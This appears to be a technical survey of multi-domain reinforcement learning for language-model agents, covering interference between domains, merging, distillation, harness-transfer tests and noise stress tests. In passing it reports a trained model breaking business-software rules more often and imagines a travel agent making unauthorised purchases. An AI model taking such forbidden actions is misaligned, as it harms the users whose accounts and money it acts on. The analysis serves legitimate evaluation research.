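Suppose the travel agent also learns to repair programs overnight, when nobody is there to answer questions. It earns a reward in booking for asking the customer to confirm before it pays, while asking a question during a repair makes the attempt fail. The prompts look different, so a large enough model can learn when to ask. But the two domains share parameters, so an update that makes questions more likely in one may also make them more likely in the other.

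For a small update, the effect on booking is easy to calculate. Let $g_b$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of success in booking and repair, $w_b$ and $w_r$ the domains' shares of the mixture, and $\eta$ the step size. Then

$$\Delta R_b \approx \eta\left(w_b \|g_b\|^2 + w_r \langle g_b, g_r\rangle\right)$$

If the gradients point partly against each other, $\langle g_b, g_r\rangle$ is negative and training on repair makes the model worse at booking, which is called interference. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain how mixed training can improve the joint objective while making one domain worse.

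In a hypothetical example, an update on booking alone would raise booking success by 0.8 points and lower repair success by 0.3, while an update on repair alone would raise repair by 0.2 and lower booking by 0.3. With equal shares of the training mixture, booking gains 0.25 points and repair loses 0.05, so the average rises by 0.10 even though repair gets worse. Both domains improve if repair makes up between 60% and about 73% of the mixture. A developer who tracks both scores can therefore correct for the conflict between the domains by changing their shares.

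An agent forgets a domain when that domain's share of training drops to zero. If it learns booking first and repair afterwards, every repair update makes it worse at booking, and no further booking training reverses the loss. The common practice of keeping the version of the model that does best in the current domain, regardless of how it does in earlier ones, can make forgetting worse. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) does this at each stage of its sequential runs.

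Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured forgetting in Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with four billion parameters, using 5,000 training problems per domain. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on a science test. Further training on mathematics cut that to 25.4%. In the opposite order, the model reached 40.8% in science and kept its mathematics score. They also trained on three domains in sequence and in one mixture:

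| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The mixture had the best average and the best score in its weakest domain, but lost about two points in mathematics. Forgetting can't explain everything in the table. In the worst sequence, logic was trained last, yet the model reached only 63.8% on it, so the earlier training seems to have made logic harder to learn. The small-update formula can't explain the effect of order either, because $\langle g_b, g_r\rangle$ is the same in both directions, so the differences must build up over many updates.

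### Adding a domain to the mixture

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on every combination of mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The last column shows the average across seven tests. The programming score in the bottom row is inferred from the published averages.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
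| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Programming | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and programming | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics and programming | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

Training on mathematics and puzzles together raised the overall average by 17 points, which masked a 23-point drop in programming. The separate runs gave no indication of a drop this large, since mathematics alone lowered programming by only three points and puzzles alone raised it by four.

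Adding programming problems fixed this. The three-domain model has the highest average in the table, and its lowest domain score, 49.7, is higher than any other model's lowest score. Training on more domains therefore improved the worst case in this experiment, but the three-domain model scored 12 points lower on puzzles than the model trained only on puzzles. The broader mixtures also contained more problems, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

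Later work disagrees about how much mixing domains hurts performance. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and tool use, again with Qwen3-4B-Base. The mixed model beat the specialist for the relevant domain on six of nine tests, and its biggest loss was 2.3 points, in programming. Training on the other four domains alone didn't improve tool use, but adding them to tool-use training did. Mixed training also badly damaged the model's ability to verify the steps of its own work, which its benchmark scores don't show.

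*One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports less favourable results for joint training. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on four domains at once performed clearly worse than separately trained models in mathematics, chat and instruction-following, and slightly worse in programming.

### Specialists, one mixed run and distillation compared

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, offer the most complete comparison. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B and the same five domains as *To Mix or To Merge*. For each domain they trained a specialist for 300 steps. They then made a single general model in three ways:

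- Weight merging adds 60% of every specialist's parameter changes to the original model, with no further training.
- Mixed reinforcement learning trains the original model on all five domains together for 800 steps.
- Distillation trains the original model for 300 steps to imitate the specialist for each prompt's domain.

The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks, as well as three of the individual scores: AIME 2026 (mathematics), IFBench (following precise instructions) and BFCL (tool use). The specialists' row combines scores from five models, each tested in its own domain.

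| Model | Average | AIME 2026 | IFBench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4B** original | 57.0 | 53.1 | 30.3 | 63.9 |
| 4B specialists | 63.9 | 58.4 | 49.0 | 72.2 |
| 4B weight merging | 63.7 | 61.6 | 41.0 | 71.8 |
| 4B mixed run | 62.3 | 59.0 | 39.8 | 71.3 |
| 4B distillation | 63.3 | 57.5 | 47.3 | 72.4 |
| **8B** original | 42.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 | 58.6 |
| 8B specialists | 53.8 | 39.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 |
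| 8B weight merging | 53.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B mixed run | 54.6 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 65.6 |
| 8B distillation | 53.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 62.2 |

The three general models' averages are within 1.4 points of one another at each size. On IFBench, however, the 4B mixed model scores 9.2 points below the specialist.

That loss came mostly from training on fewer instruction-following prompts, rather than from interference between domains. Instruction-following made up 19% of the mixture, so the mixed run used about 19,500 such prompts, while the specialist trained on 38,400. When Wu and colleagues plotted both models' scores against the number of instruction-following prompts, the two curves nearly coincided. In mathematics, by contrast, the 8B mixed model saw a third fewer prompts than the specialist and still scored 7.3 points higher on AIME 2026, because training on science and programming helped.

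Some of the gap in *One Step, One Lead* may have the same cause, since each domain in a mixed run gets only part of every batch when runs are compared after the same number of steps. Wu and colleagues' mixed runs also trailed at step 300 and later caught up in mathematics.

The one clear case of harm came from training the 4B model only on instruction-following, which lowered its BFCL score from 63.9 to 54.1, even though its average over the eight benchmarks rose from 57.0 to 58.9. The mixed run, which included tool-use tasks, raised the BFCL score to 71.3. Training the 8B model only on instruction-following lowered its BFCL score by just 0.9 points, so the size of such losses is hard to predict from one model to another.

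### Which method protects the weakest domain

Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because some tests are harder than others. A better guide is regret, the gap between a model's score and the best achievable score. The specialists' scores give one estimate of that best score. A stricter estimate uses the highest score on each benchmark from any fully trained model, specialist or general. The table shows regret under both estimates for Wu and colleagues' results, along with each method's total compute, including specialist training where the method requires it.

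| Method | GPU-hours, 4B / 8B | Largest gap to the specialists, 4B / 8B | Largest gap to the best model, 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight merging | 5,220 / 4,670 | 8.0 / 5.8 | 8.0 / 5.8 |
| Mixed run | 3,042 / 3,138 | 9.2 / 5.0 | 9.2 / 5.0 |
| Distillation | 5,960 / 5,569 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 4.1 / 8.6 |

Distillation gives the best result in the weakest domain at both model sizes when scores are compared with those of the specialists. If the baseline is instead the best available model, distillation ranks last at 8B, because it was trained to imitate a mathematics specialist that did worse at mathematics than the mixed run. A distilled model is unlikely to outperform its teachers, since its objective rewards only resemblance to them.

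The mixed run uses about 60% as much compute as training five specialists, so a developer could use the difference for more instruction-following training, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this. *To Mix or To Merge* similarly reports that its mixed run used 58.3% of the GPU-hours of specialists plus distillation. The mixed run averaged 61.2, compared with 61.6 for specialists plus distillation. When the researchers held the total at 1,000 training steps, the mixed run beat the separate ones by 4.15 points on average.

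Automatically adjusting each domain's share of training doesn't necessarily help the weakest domain. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a curriculum that picks the next training domain partly by how much an update there would improve the others. There is little transfer between instruction-following and other domains in either direction, so it would score poorly on that criterion, even though it was where Wu and colleagues' mixed models fell furthest short.

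None of the three methods enabled the 4B model to solve a wider range of mathematics problems. All three beat the original model with one attempt per AIME problem, but Wu and colleagues could no longer distinguish them from it with 32 attempts. On this evidence, combining domains makes existing abilities more reliable but helps little where the original model never succeeds.

### Why developers reached opposite conclusions

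DeepSeek-AI has supported training domains both together and separately. It credited the single mixed reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-V3.2* with avoiding forgetting. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it replaced that stage with distillation, which it said practically avoids the degradation often seen in mixed reinforcement learning.

The two statements are compatible because they involve different baselines. The first is about how a mixed run compares with training in successive stages, and Yang and colleagues' results support it. The second is about how a mixed run compares with specialists, and the instruction-following results support it. DeepSeek-AI published no direct comparison of its own, so it isn't possible to say how large either effect was in its models.

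The recipes are also more similar than they sound. V3.2 used specialist models too, in six domains including mathematics, programming and agentic search. The specialists generated worked examples, and a general model trained on these examples scored only slightly below the specialists. The mixed training stage then closed the gap. Unlike the mixed runs in the small experiments, this stage started from a model that already had most of the skills.

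Besides concerns about unequal learning signals and spreading failures, *K2-Horizon* gives practical reasons for training specialists. Separate teams could work on separate computing clusters, and each specialist could have its own settings. The tool-use specialist, for example, made 128 attempts per prompt, while the instruction-following one made eight. The developers say they chose specialists to avoid spending time on stabilising mixed training, and they expect to return to mixed training later. Their report is therefore weak evidence that mixing fails.

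It is better evidence that merging works at a large scale. The model has 375 billion parameters, and the merge took a few minutes.

| Test | Before specialist training | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Bench banking | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
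| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | none | 46.1 |

The merged model matched or beat most of the specialists and improved at terminal work, which had no specialist. But it lost about a third of the gain in banking. The developers then did another round of supervised fine-tuning to address the gaps found in testing.

Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* argues that training signals from different kinds of programming work often conflict. For example, repairing software depends on passing tests, while designing a web page requires taste. The introduction calls the report's method of combining specialist models "lossless", but a later section reports a slight loss compared with the separate specialists and attributes it to limited capacity and interference between domains.

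### How distillation sets priorities

The distillation loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum of differences between the model in training, called the student, and its specialist teachers. At each point in a text that the student has written, the difference from teacher $E$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, the small pieces from which a model builds text. The sum is zero when student and teacher agree, and large when the student often does something that the teacher would rarely do.

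In a simplified example, the travel agent's choice after a timeout is a single token. The student resends the booking request 80% of the time and checks for an existing booking 20% of the time. The teacher resends 10% of the time and checks 90%. The difference is $0.8\ln 8 + 0.2\ln(2/9) \approx 1.36$, and training reduces it by making the student check more often. Using the student's own text has the advantage that the correction comes in a situation the student got into. The correction also covers every token, whereas a verifier gives one reward for the whole attempt.

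Now add a second teacher that resends 90% of the time, and suppose that nothing in the prompt indicates which teacher is right. If the weights $w_1$ (on the teacher that resends) and $w_2$ (on the one that checks) add up to 1, the student minimises the weighted sum by resending with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 9^{\,w_1 - w_2}$$

The student resends half the time with equal weights, and 79% of the time with a weight of 0.8 on the teacher that resends. This calculation doesn't include the two policies' failure rates or the harm a double booking causes. DeepSeek-AI's weights are typically based on each specialist's importance, so they reflect the developer's priorities rather than a worst-case rule.

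Developers avoid most such conflicts by matching teachers to tasks, so that a mathematics specialist teaches the mathematics problems. A student with enough capacity can then copy each teacher in its own domain, however the domains are weighted. If capacity or training time runs out, the weighting determines which domain stays furthest from its teacher. Kuaishou chooses the best-performing specialist for each task and adds an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, so its student can also learn directly from success and failure. This could let the student surpass a teacher, though the reward is still an average over tasks.

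### Breadth without one broad run

A general model can therefore acquire broad skills without one broad reinforcement-learning run, so counting the domains or environments in a single run may understate the variety behind the final model. Some of that variety may come from the specialists' own training. For example, *K2-Horizon*'s search specialist trained with randomly changed tool names, parameter names and instructions, so that it wouldn't depend on one interface. All attempts at the same prompt used the same names and instructions, which kept GRPO's comparison between them fair.

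Specialist models also help developers find domains where the general model is weak, because each specialist provides a score that the general model should match. A single mixed run provides no such score, so developers may mistake a domain that got too little training for one that is hard.

But this protection works only at the level of domains. A booking specialist trained on average reward may still resend a request after a timeout without checking whether the first one went through. If so, a student that copies it perfectly will double-book in the same rare systems as the specialist.

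## Transfer tests: new harnesses, task formats and longer work

A transfer test changes a specific condition after training, such as the harness, the kind of task or the length of the work, and measures how much of the improvement remains. Models usually keep much of it, but the share varies widely with the change, and researchers seldom publish the score for the new setting where the model does worst.

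Some changes take a model further from its training than others. Suppose the travel agent has practised in one harness that renames its tools and in another that shortens its record of the conversation. A harness that does both is a near shift, because the agent has trained on each change separately. A job in accounting software, or one that lasts eight hours, is a far shift if nothing in training resembled it. The distinction is a matter of degree and depends on all of the model's training, including earlier training that its developer may not have described.

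### Building 243 harnesses from five parts

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the harness while keeping the tasks and their environments the same. They divided a harness into five components and wrote three versions of each:

- The system prompt gives its instructions plainly, inside a description of a fictional product, or as a role-playing story.
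- The tools have their original names, related names or meaningless ones. Both altered versions add decoy tools that do nothing.
- Tool results arrive plain or with one of two kinds of technical metadata.
- The harness keeps the whole history, or summarises all but the last five turns, or keeps only three turns and moves the summary to a file.
- The model works freely, must plan first, or must plan and then check its progress every three steps.

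These versions combine into $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that each version appears six times and each pair of versions from different components appears twice. They tested on 18 others and on Claude Code, which was also not used in training. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after 300 steps of GRPO, either in the plain harness alone or across the 18. All three benchmarks consist of office and computer work.

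| Benchmark and test harness | Before training | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGym-Bench, mean of 18 held-out | 18.08 | 37.33 | 52.78 |
| ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | 33.90 | 38.96 | 45.37 |
| PinchBench, mean of 18 held-out | 32.69 | 45.60 | 56.24 |
| PinchBench, Claude Code | 32.74 | 40.95 | 51.47 |
| JobBench-Easy, mean of 18 held-out | 7.16 | 10.24 | 13.55 |
| JobBench-Easy, Claude Code | 6.78 | 5.79 | 14.83 |

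Training across harnesses did better in every row. On JobBench-Easy under Claude Code, training in one harness left the model slightly worse than no training. The same happened to a 30-billion-parameter model on PinchBench, where its score under Claude Code fell from 51.48 to 50.25. Falls of about a point may be noise, but they suggest that the improvement from training in one harness can disappear in another.

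The held-out harnesses are similar to the 18 used to train the multi-harness model. Its training included every version of every component, and the published lists show that eight of the test harnesses differ from the closest training harness in one component and the other ten in two. The change was larger for the model trained in the plain harness, because on average more than three of the five components were new to it.

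Covering every pair of versions is enough if problems come from one component or from two acting together, but some problems may involve three. For example, an agent might cope with meaningless tool names and a shortened history if the harness makes it check its progress, but lose track of a booking without those checks. There are 270 three-way combinations, and 18 harnesses can cover at most 180 of them.

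### Which harnesses matter, and how many

Claude Code is the harder test, and there the advantage of training in varied harnesses depends heavily on which single-harness model is used for comparison. Bai and colleagues also trained the 4B model separately in each of three other harnesses. The results below are averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Training harness | 18 held-out harnesses | Claude Code |
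|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 31.06 | 28.57 |
| Best of the three other single harnesses | 35.79 | 36.11 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.86 | 37.22 |

The best single harness used decoy tools, added metadata, shortened the history and required planning with regular checks. On Claude Code, training in this harness alone scored within 1.1 points of training in all 18. Most of the 8.7-point advantage of training in all 18 over training in the plain harness may therefore come from practising under more demanding conditions, with variety itself adding a little. On recombined harnesses, however, training in all 18 scored about five points higher than training in the best single harness.

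The choice of harnesses mattered more than their number. Training on a balanced set of 18 harnesses raised the ClawGym-Bench score by 15.5 points, and training on three that together included every version raised it by 11.4. On PinchBench, the three gave only a third of the gain from the 18. A model trained on 18 randomly chosen harnesses scored 47.90 on ClawGym-Bench, about five points below the model trained on the balanced set. Training on all 243 harnesses also did worse than training on the balanced set, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. Both runs used 4,800 prompts, so each of the 243 harnesses received only about 20, compared with 267 for each of the 18.

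Bai and colleagues computed a score in each of the 18 test harnesses but published only the mean, so the worst score is unknown. The mean of 52.78 could include a zero in one harness if the other 17 averaged 55.9. A closer comparison of two harnesses showed that their rewards were better aligned after varied training. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the other 16.

For the 30B model, the published figures allow a rough estimate of the lowest score it could have had in any held-out harness. After training across harnesses, it scored 59.63 on ClawGym-Bench in the plain harness and averaged 58.60 in the held-out ones. If it did no better in any held-out harness than in the plain one, its lowest score was at least about 41. After training in the plain harness alone, it scored 59.82 there and averaged 48.12 in the held-out ones, and the same reasoning gives no useful limit. Varied training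 therefore barely lowered the score in the plain harness and probably raised the lowest held-out score, although it optimised an average.

### When one harness fails

*DCAS* (2026) tested SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, a programming model fine-tuned on recorded agent runs, in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software. It reports a separate score for each harness, which a mean would hide.

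| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 8.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the mean score by 16 points but barely changed the lowest score, which now came from a different harness, OpenCode. OpenCode couldn't parse the fine-tuned model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. The model could still repair software, and a small adapter program might fix the problem, but without one, OpenCode users would have been better off with the original model.

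This was supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning causes such failures. A milder case is KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which Kuaishou built from an Alibaba model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *LEGO-RL* (2026) retested it and found that it beat the Alibaba model by 3.4 points under Claude Code, the harness in which Kuaishou had reported its results, but trailed it by 0.4 points under OpenHands. The 0.4-point difference is only two tasks in 500, which suggests that the gain disappeared rather than that the model got worse.

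Training on several formats helps with the simplest of these failures. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba increased the number of tool-call formats in the training data while holding the amount of data fixed, and the model handled unseen formats more reliably. In five formats based on popular programming harnesses, the finished model followed the required template between 83% and 98% of the time. However, *DCAS* finds that a model trained on several formats still relies on the conventions of its training harnesses. In *Harness-S* (2026), a 4B model first solved some tasks only with the help of modified harnesses, then learned to solve them in its original one. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, it outperformed a model trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but it still scored lower than it did in its original harness.

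A model may score lower in a new harness because that harness helps it less. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) moved a personal-assistant model to a stronger harness without retraining it, and the model's chance of solving a task within three attempts rose from 59.6% to 73.9%. The best comparison therefore uses the same new harness to test the model before and after training.

Harness changes now seem to matter less for the strongest open models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three of them, including Kimi K3, on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, and the choice of harness only 0.3%. But a harness can explain little of the variance and still cause a meaningful loss. One model, Inkling, solved 5.8 to 7.5 percentage points fewer tasks in its worst harness than in the other two. Even if all three models had lost seven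 points in one harness, the harness would have explained less than 1% of the variance, because pass-or-fail results vary much more for other reasons, including differences in task difficulty.

### 1,700 coding tasks and six benchmarks

If transfer required varied training tasks, training on a small set of similar tasks should produce gains mainly on tasks like those in the set. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work at Surge AI, the company that built the tasks, tested such a set in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. It has 1,000 tasks that involve changing software repositories and 700 command-line tasks. The total is about 2% of the number of agent tasks in DeepSeek-V3.2's training. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, for one pass through the set, in a simple harness that offers only a command line.

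| Benchmark | Main change from training | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | None in format | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness, Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
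| SWE-Marathon | Work lasting hours, new harness, Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores rose, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Together, the results are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, counting the two related versions of Terminal-Bench once), but the individual gains are much less certain. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, where the number of tasks solved rose from 1 to 5 out of 20. SWE-Marathon is also the only test of very long work and the only one run in Claude Code, so the evidence for transfer to the setting furthest from training is just four extra successes. The intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for how much the results might vary with a second training run.

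The result on the other new harness has a different weakness. Mehta and colleagues took the original model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from a public leaderboard instead of running the model themselves. When they ran it on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5%, compared with 31.0% on the public leaderboard. A similar 4.5-point discrepancy could explain part of the 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not all of it.

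Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to better habits of finishing work. Before training, most of the model's failed attempts on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failure passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, the model implemented 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. On tasks it could solve only after training, the model tended to follow the whole specification, base its tests on the request instead of its own code, and create an independent check when none existed. For a decompression program with no reference version, it first wrote a compressor to generate test files. They read only pairs in which training had turned failure into success, so these habits explain the gains, but the comparison doesn't show how often the same habits fail.

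The reward encouraged such care. Let $P_i$ be 1 if existing function $i$ still works and 0 if the change broke it, and let $F_j$ be the score on each of the $N_F$ checks of the new feature. For the repository tasks, the reward is equivalent to

$$R = \left(\min_i P_i\right) \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_j F_j$$

The model can earn partial credit for the new feature, but it gets no reward if it breaks even one old function. This is a worst-case rule within a single task, but training still averages the reward over tasks. A comparable reward for the travel agent would give nothing for a new booking if the agent had damaged an existing one.

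### What a narrow set implies for breadth

The success of training on 1,700 tasks weakens the claim that transfer requires tens of thousands of tasks or a wide range of domains. It agrees with the earlier result that agents trained on two kinds of terminal work improved in six others. If training transfers because agents learn a habit of checking, a few well-built environments that penalize carelessness may teach that habit as well as many environments that don't penalize it.

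But the set is less narrow than its size suggests. Its repository tasks use real projects with different code and tests, so strictly speaking it contains many environments, though it has only two formats and one harness. Kimi K2.7 Code had also learned to program from extensive earlier training. The final 1,700 tasks may have made broad existing skills more reliable, in which case the narrow set depended on that earlier breadth. Mehta and colleagues didn't compare the set with 1,700 tasks from more families, which would have directly tested whether more breadth helps. The trained model also still failed 61 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, so a model can improve under a shift and remain very unreliable.

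### Nemotron and the gains that did not transfer

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026), also from Surge AI, makes the limits of narrow training easier to see because it includes tests in which nothing improved. Mehta and Chen trained five separate versions of an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, each on one expert-built dataset. On twelve main benchmarks, the versions gained between 4.5 and 13.8 points in their own domains, although the interval for one gain, on DeepSWE, includes zero. The table compares some of these results with results on tests less similar to the training tasks.

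| Training data | Main test | Gain | Changed test | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenCode | +6.3 | Same tasks in Terminus 2 | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
| Software | SWE-bench Pro V2 | +5.2 | SWE-bench Verified, same harness | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |
| Charts | Chartography with tools | +11.2 | Same charts without tools | +0.2 (−2.6 to 2.8) |
| Charts | ChartMuseum with tools | +6.45 | Same charts without tools | +1.75 (0.3 to 3.2) |
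| Single requests with many constraints | ComplexConstraints | +8.2 | MultiChallenge, long conversations | +8.3 (5.5 to 11.2) |
| Documents | GDP.pdf | +13.8 | AutomationBench, business software | +8.0 (5.2 to 11.0) |

How large a shift appeared was a poor predictor of the result. More than half of the gain remained after moving from questions about PDF files to work in business software, which seems like a large shift. The model didn't improve at all on SWE-bench Verified, even though that benchmark has the same format as the software training and ran in a familiar harness. Without tools, the chart model also didn't clearly improve on three other image benchmarks: ChartQAPro, OCR-Reasoning and OCRBench v2.

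The skill each model learned explains the pattern better. The chart model measured marks by writing code, so removing the tools removed most of the benefit. The document model learned to look up a value instead of guessing it, which works equally well in a spreadsheet. It opened the relevant spreadsheets or storage folders more often than the original model, although its training had included neither.

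The Terminus 2 result conflicts somewhat with the Kimi study, which showed a gain of 14.6 points on the same benchmark and harness. This may be because the Kimi training set included 700 command-line jobs, while the Nemotron software set had only repository work. The studies also used different models and took their baselines from different sources. The Nemotron intervals for OpenCode and Terminus 2 overlap, so the harness may have had a smaller effect than the difference between the two averages.

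A model's gain on the same task can shrink when the settings differ from those used in training. Mehta and Chen trained the software version at medium reasoning effort. On repositories kept out of training, it gained 8.6 points at medium effort and 2.4 points at full effort, and the interval for the full-effort gain included zero.

Category scores give some evidence about the worst case. After training on tool use, the model's pass rate on AutomationBench rose from 14.8% to 27.5%, and its lowest score across six departments rose from 7% (sales) to 21% (marketing), even though the training objective was an average. On IFBench, which tests instruction-following, the overall score rose by 4.5 points, but success at indenting each line further than the last fell from 56.9% to 33.3%. The trained model had begun to put such lines inside code blocks, whose unindented markers broke the rule.

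The document model completed more tasks in business software after training, but the share in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, an increase that its pass rate doesn't show. For the model trained on tool use, that share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. Its rewards had penalised forbidden changes, while questions about documents give an agent little opportunity to change anything. A travel agent that improved in the same way as the document model might find more of the right flights but also make more unauthorised purchases. A company that cares mainly about its worst outcomes could reasonably prefer the untrained version.

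### DeepSeek-V3.2 in other harnesses and with unseen tools

DeepSeek-AI ran a smaller test of whether its model depends on the harness. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports SWE-bench Verified scores between 72 and 74 in the company's internal harness, Claude Code and Roo Code, and also without extended reasoning. With 500 tasks, differences this small are within ordinary sampling error, so the result looks like good evidence of robustness to the harness.

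SWE-bench Verified may be too insensitive to show the main problem, though. V3.2 can lose its earlier reasoning in Roo Code and Terminus, but extended reasoning adds only one point on SWE-bench Verified, so losing it would barely change the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, extended reasoning adds about nine points under Claude Code, where the model scored 46.4 with it and 37.1 without. DeepSeek-AI considered extended reasoning incompatible with Terminus and tested the model there without it. The score was 39.3, about seven points below the headline result of 46.4. DeepSeek-AI also doesn't say whether V3.2's training included Claude Code or Roo Code, so these may not have been new harnesses.

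DeepSeek-AI draws a stronger conclusion from three tool-use benchmarks, that V3.2 can generalise its reasoning to situations outside its training domains. The model scored 45.9 on MCP-Universe, 38.0 on MCP-Mark and 35.2 on Tool-Decathlon, and the environments and tools in these benchmarks had not appeared in its reinforcement learning. These scores alone don't support the conclusion, since the model could have earned them with skills it had before reinforcement learning. The separate experiment on synthetic tasks is better evidence because it compared scores before and after training.

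Tools that were absent from reinforcement learning may also be familiar to the model from pretraining. MCP-Mark, for example, includes work with GitHub and with Playwright, a program for controlling a web browser. Both have extensive public documentation, which may well have been in the pretraining data. Comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning subtracts whatever that documentation contributed to the original score, but it can't show whether the model learned to handle unfamiliar tools or got better at using tools it already knew about. Only the ability to handle unfamiliar tools would help with a company's private booking system. Mehta and Chen found very little overlap between their benchmarks and their own training data, but their check can't cover the data NVIDIA's model was trained on earlier. New benchmarks only reduce the problem, because a task written last month may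 use a repository that has been public for years.

V3.2's failures with the new tools show that checking one's work, a generally useful habit, can do harm in a new setting if the model hasn't learned when to stop. DeepSeek-AI found that the model often checked its work repeatedly, especially in the GitHub and Playwright tasks, until it exceeded its 128,000-token limit.

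## Stress tests: faulty tools, misleading feedback and flawed rewards

A stress test makes the environment worse on purpose, for example by breaking tools or having a customer contradict himself. It comes closer than a transfer test to measuring the worst case, because the tester picks conditions that are likely to lower performance. Even models from developers who train on many tasks and environments lose a good part of their accuracy in these tests. Training with faults recovers some of the loss, but neither that nor training on more environments can correct a mistake in the reward that many of the environments share.

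### Ten kinds of noise

To build *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched records of conversations between users and agents for common and serious problems. They then added these problems to existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. The examples in the table apply their categories to the travel agent.

| Source | Kind of noise | Example |
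|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous instructions | The customer wants "somewhere nice" |
| User | Inconsistent instructions | The customer asks for a direct flight, then for a stopover |
| User | Redundant information | The customer describes last year's holiday at length |
| User | Topic drift | The customer starts discussing restaurants halfway through |
| User | Boundary probing | The customer asks for things the agent can't know |
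| Tool | Execution failure | The hotel search returns a server error |
| Tool | Incomplete response | The list of trains breaks off |
| Tool | Erroneous output | A room has the wrong price |
| Tool | Misleading signal | A result points the agent to an unsuitable hotel |
| Tool | Redundant information | The result contains pages of irrelevant data |

A language model generates the noise. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised its prompt to reduce the performance of one strong agent, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. They then used the final prompt, unchanged, to test all 24 models. Without the solvability condition, the generator could make the agent fail by deleting the only flight. In theory, regret addresses this problem of impossible environments.

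On average, the models lost 20.8% of their accuracy. The table gives success rates on τ²-bench, in per cent, for some of them.

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, extended reasoning | 87 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| GLM-4.6, extended reasoning | 75 | 68 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 73 | 65 | 57 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 |
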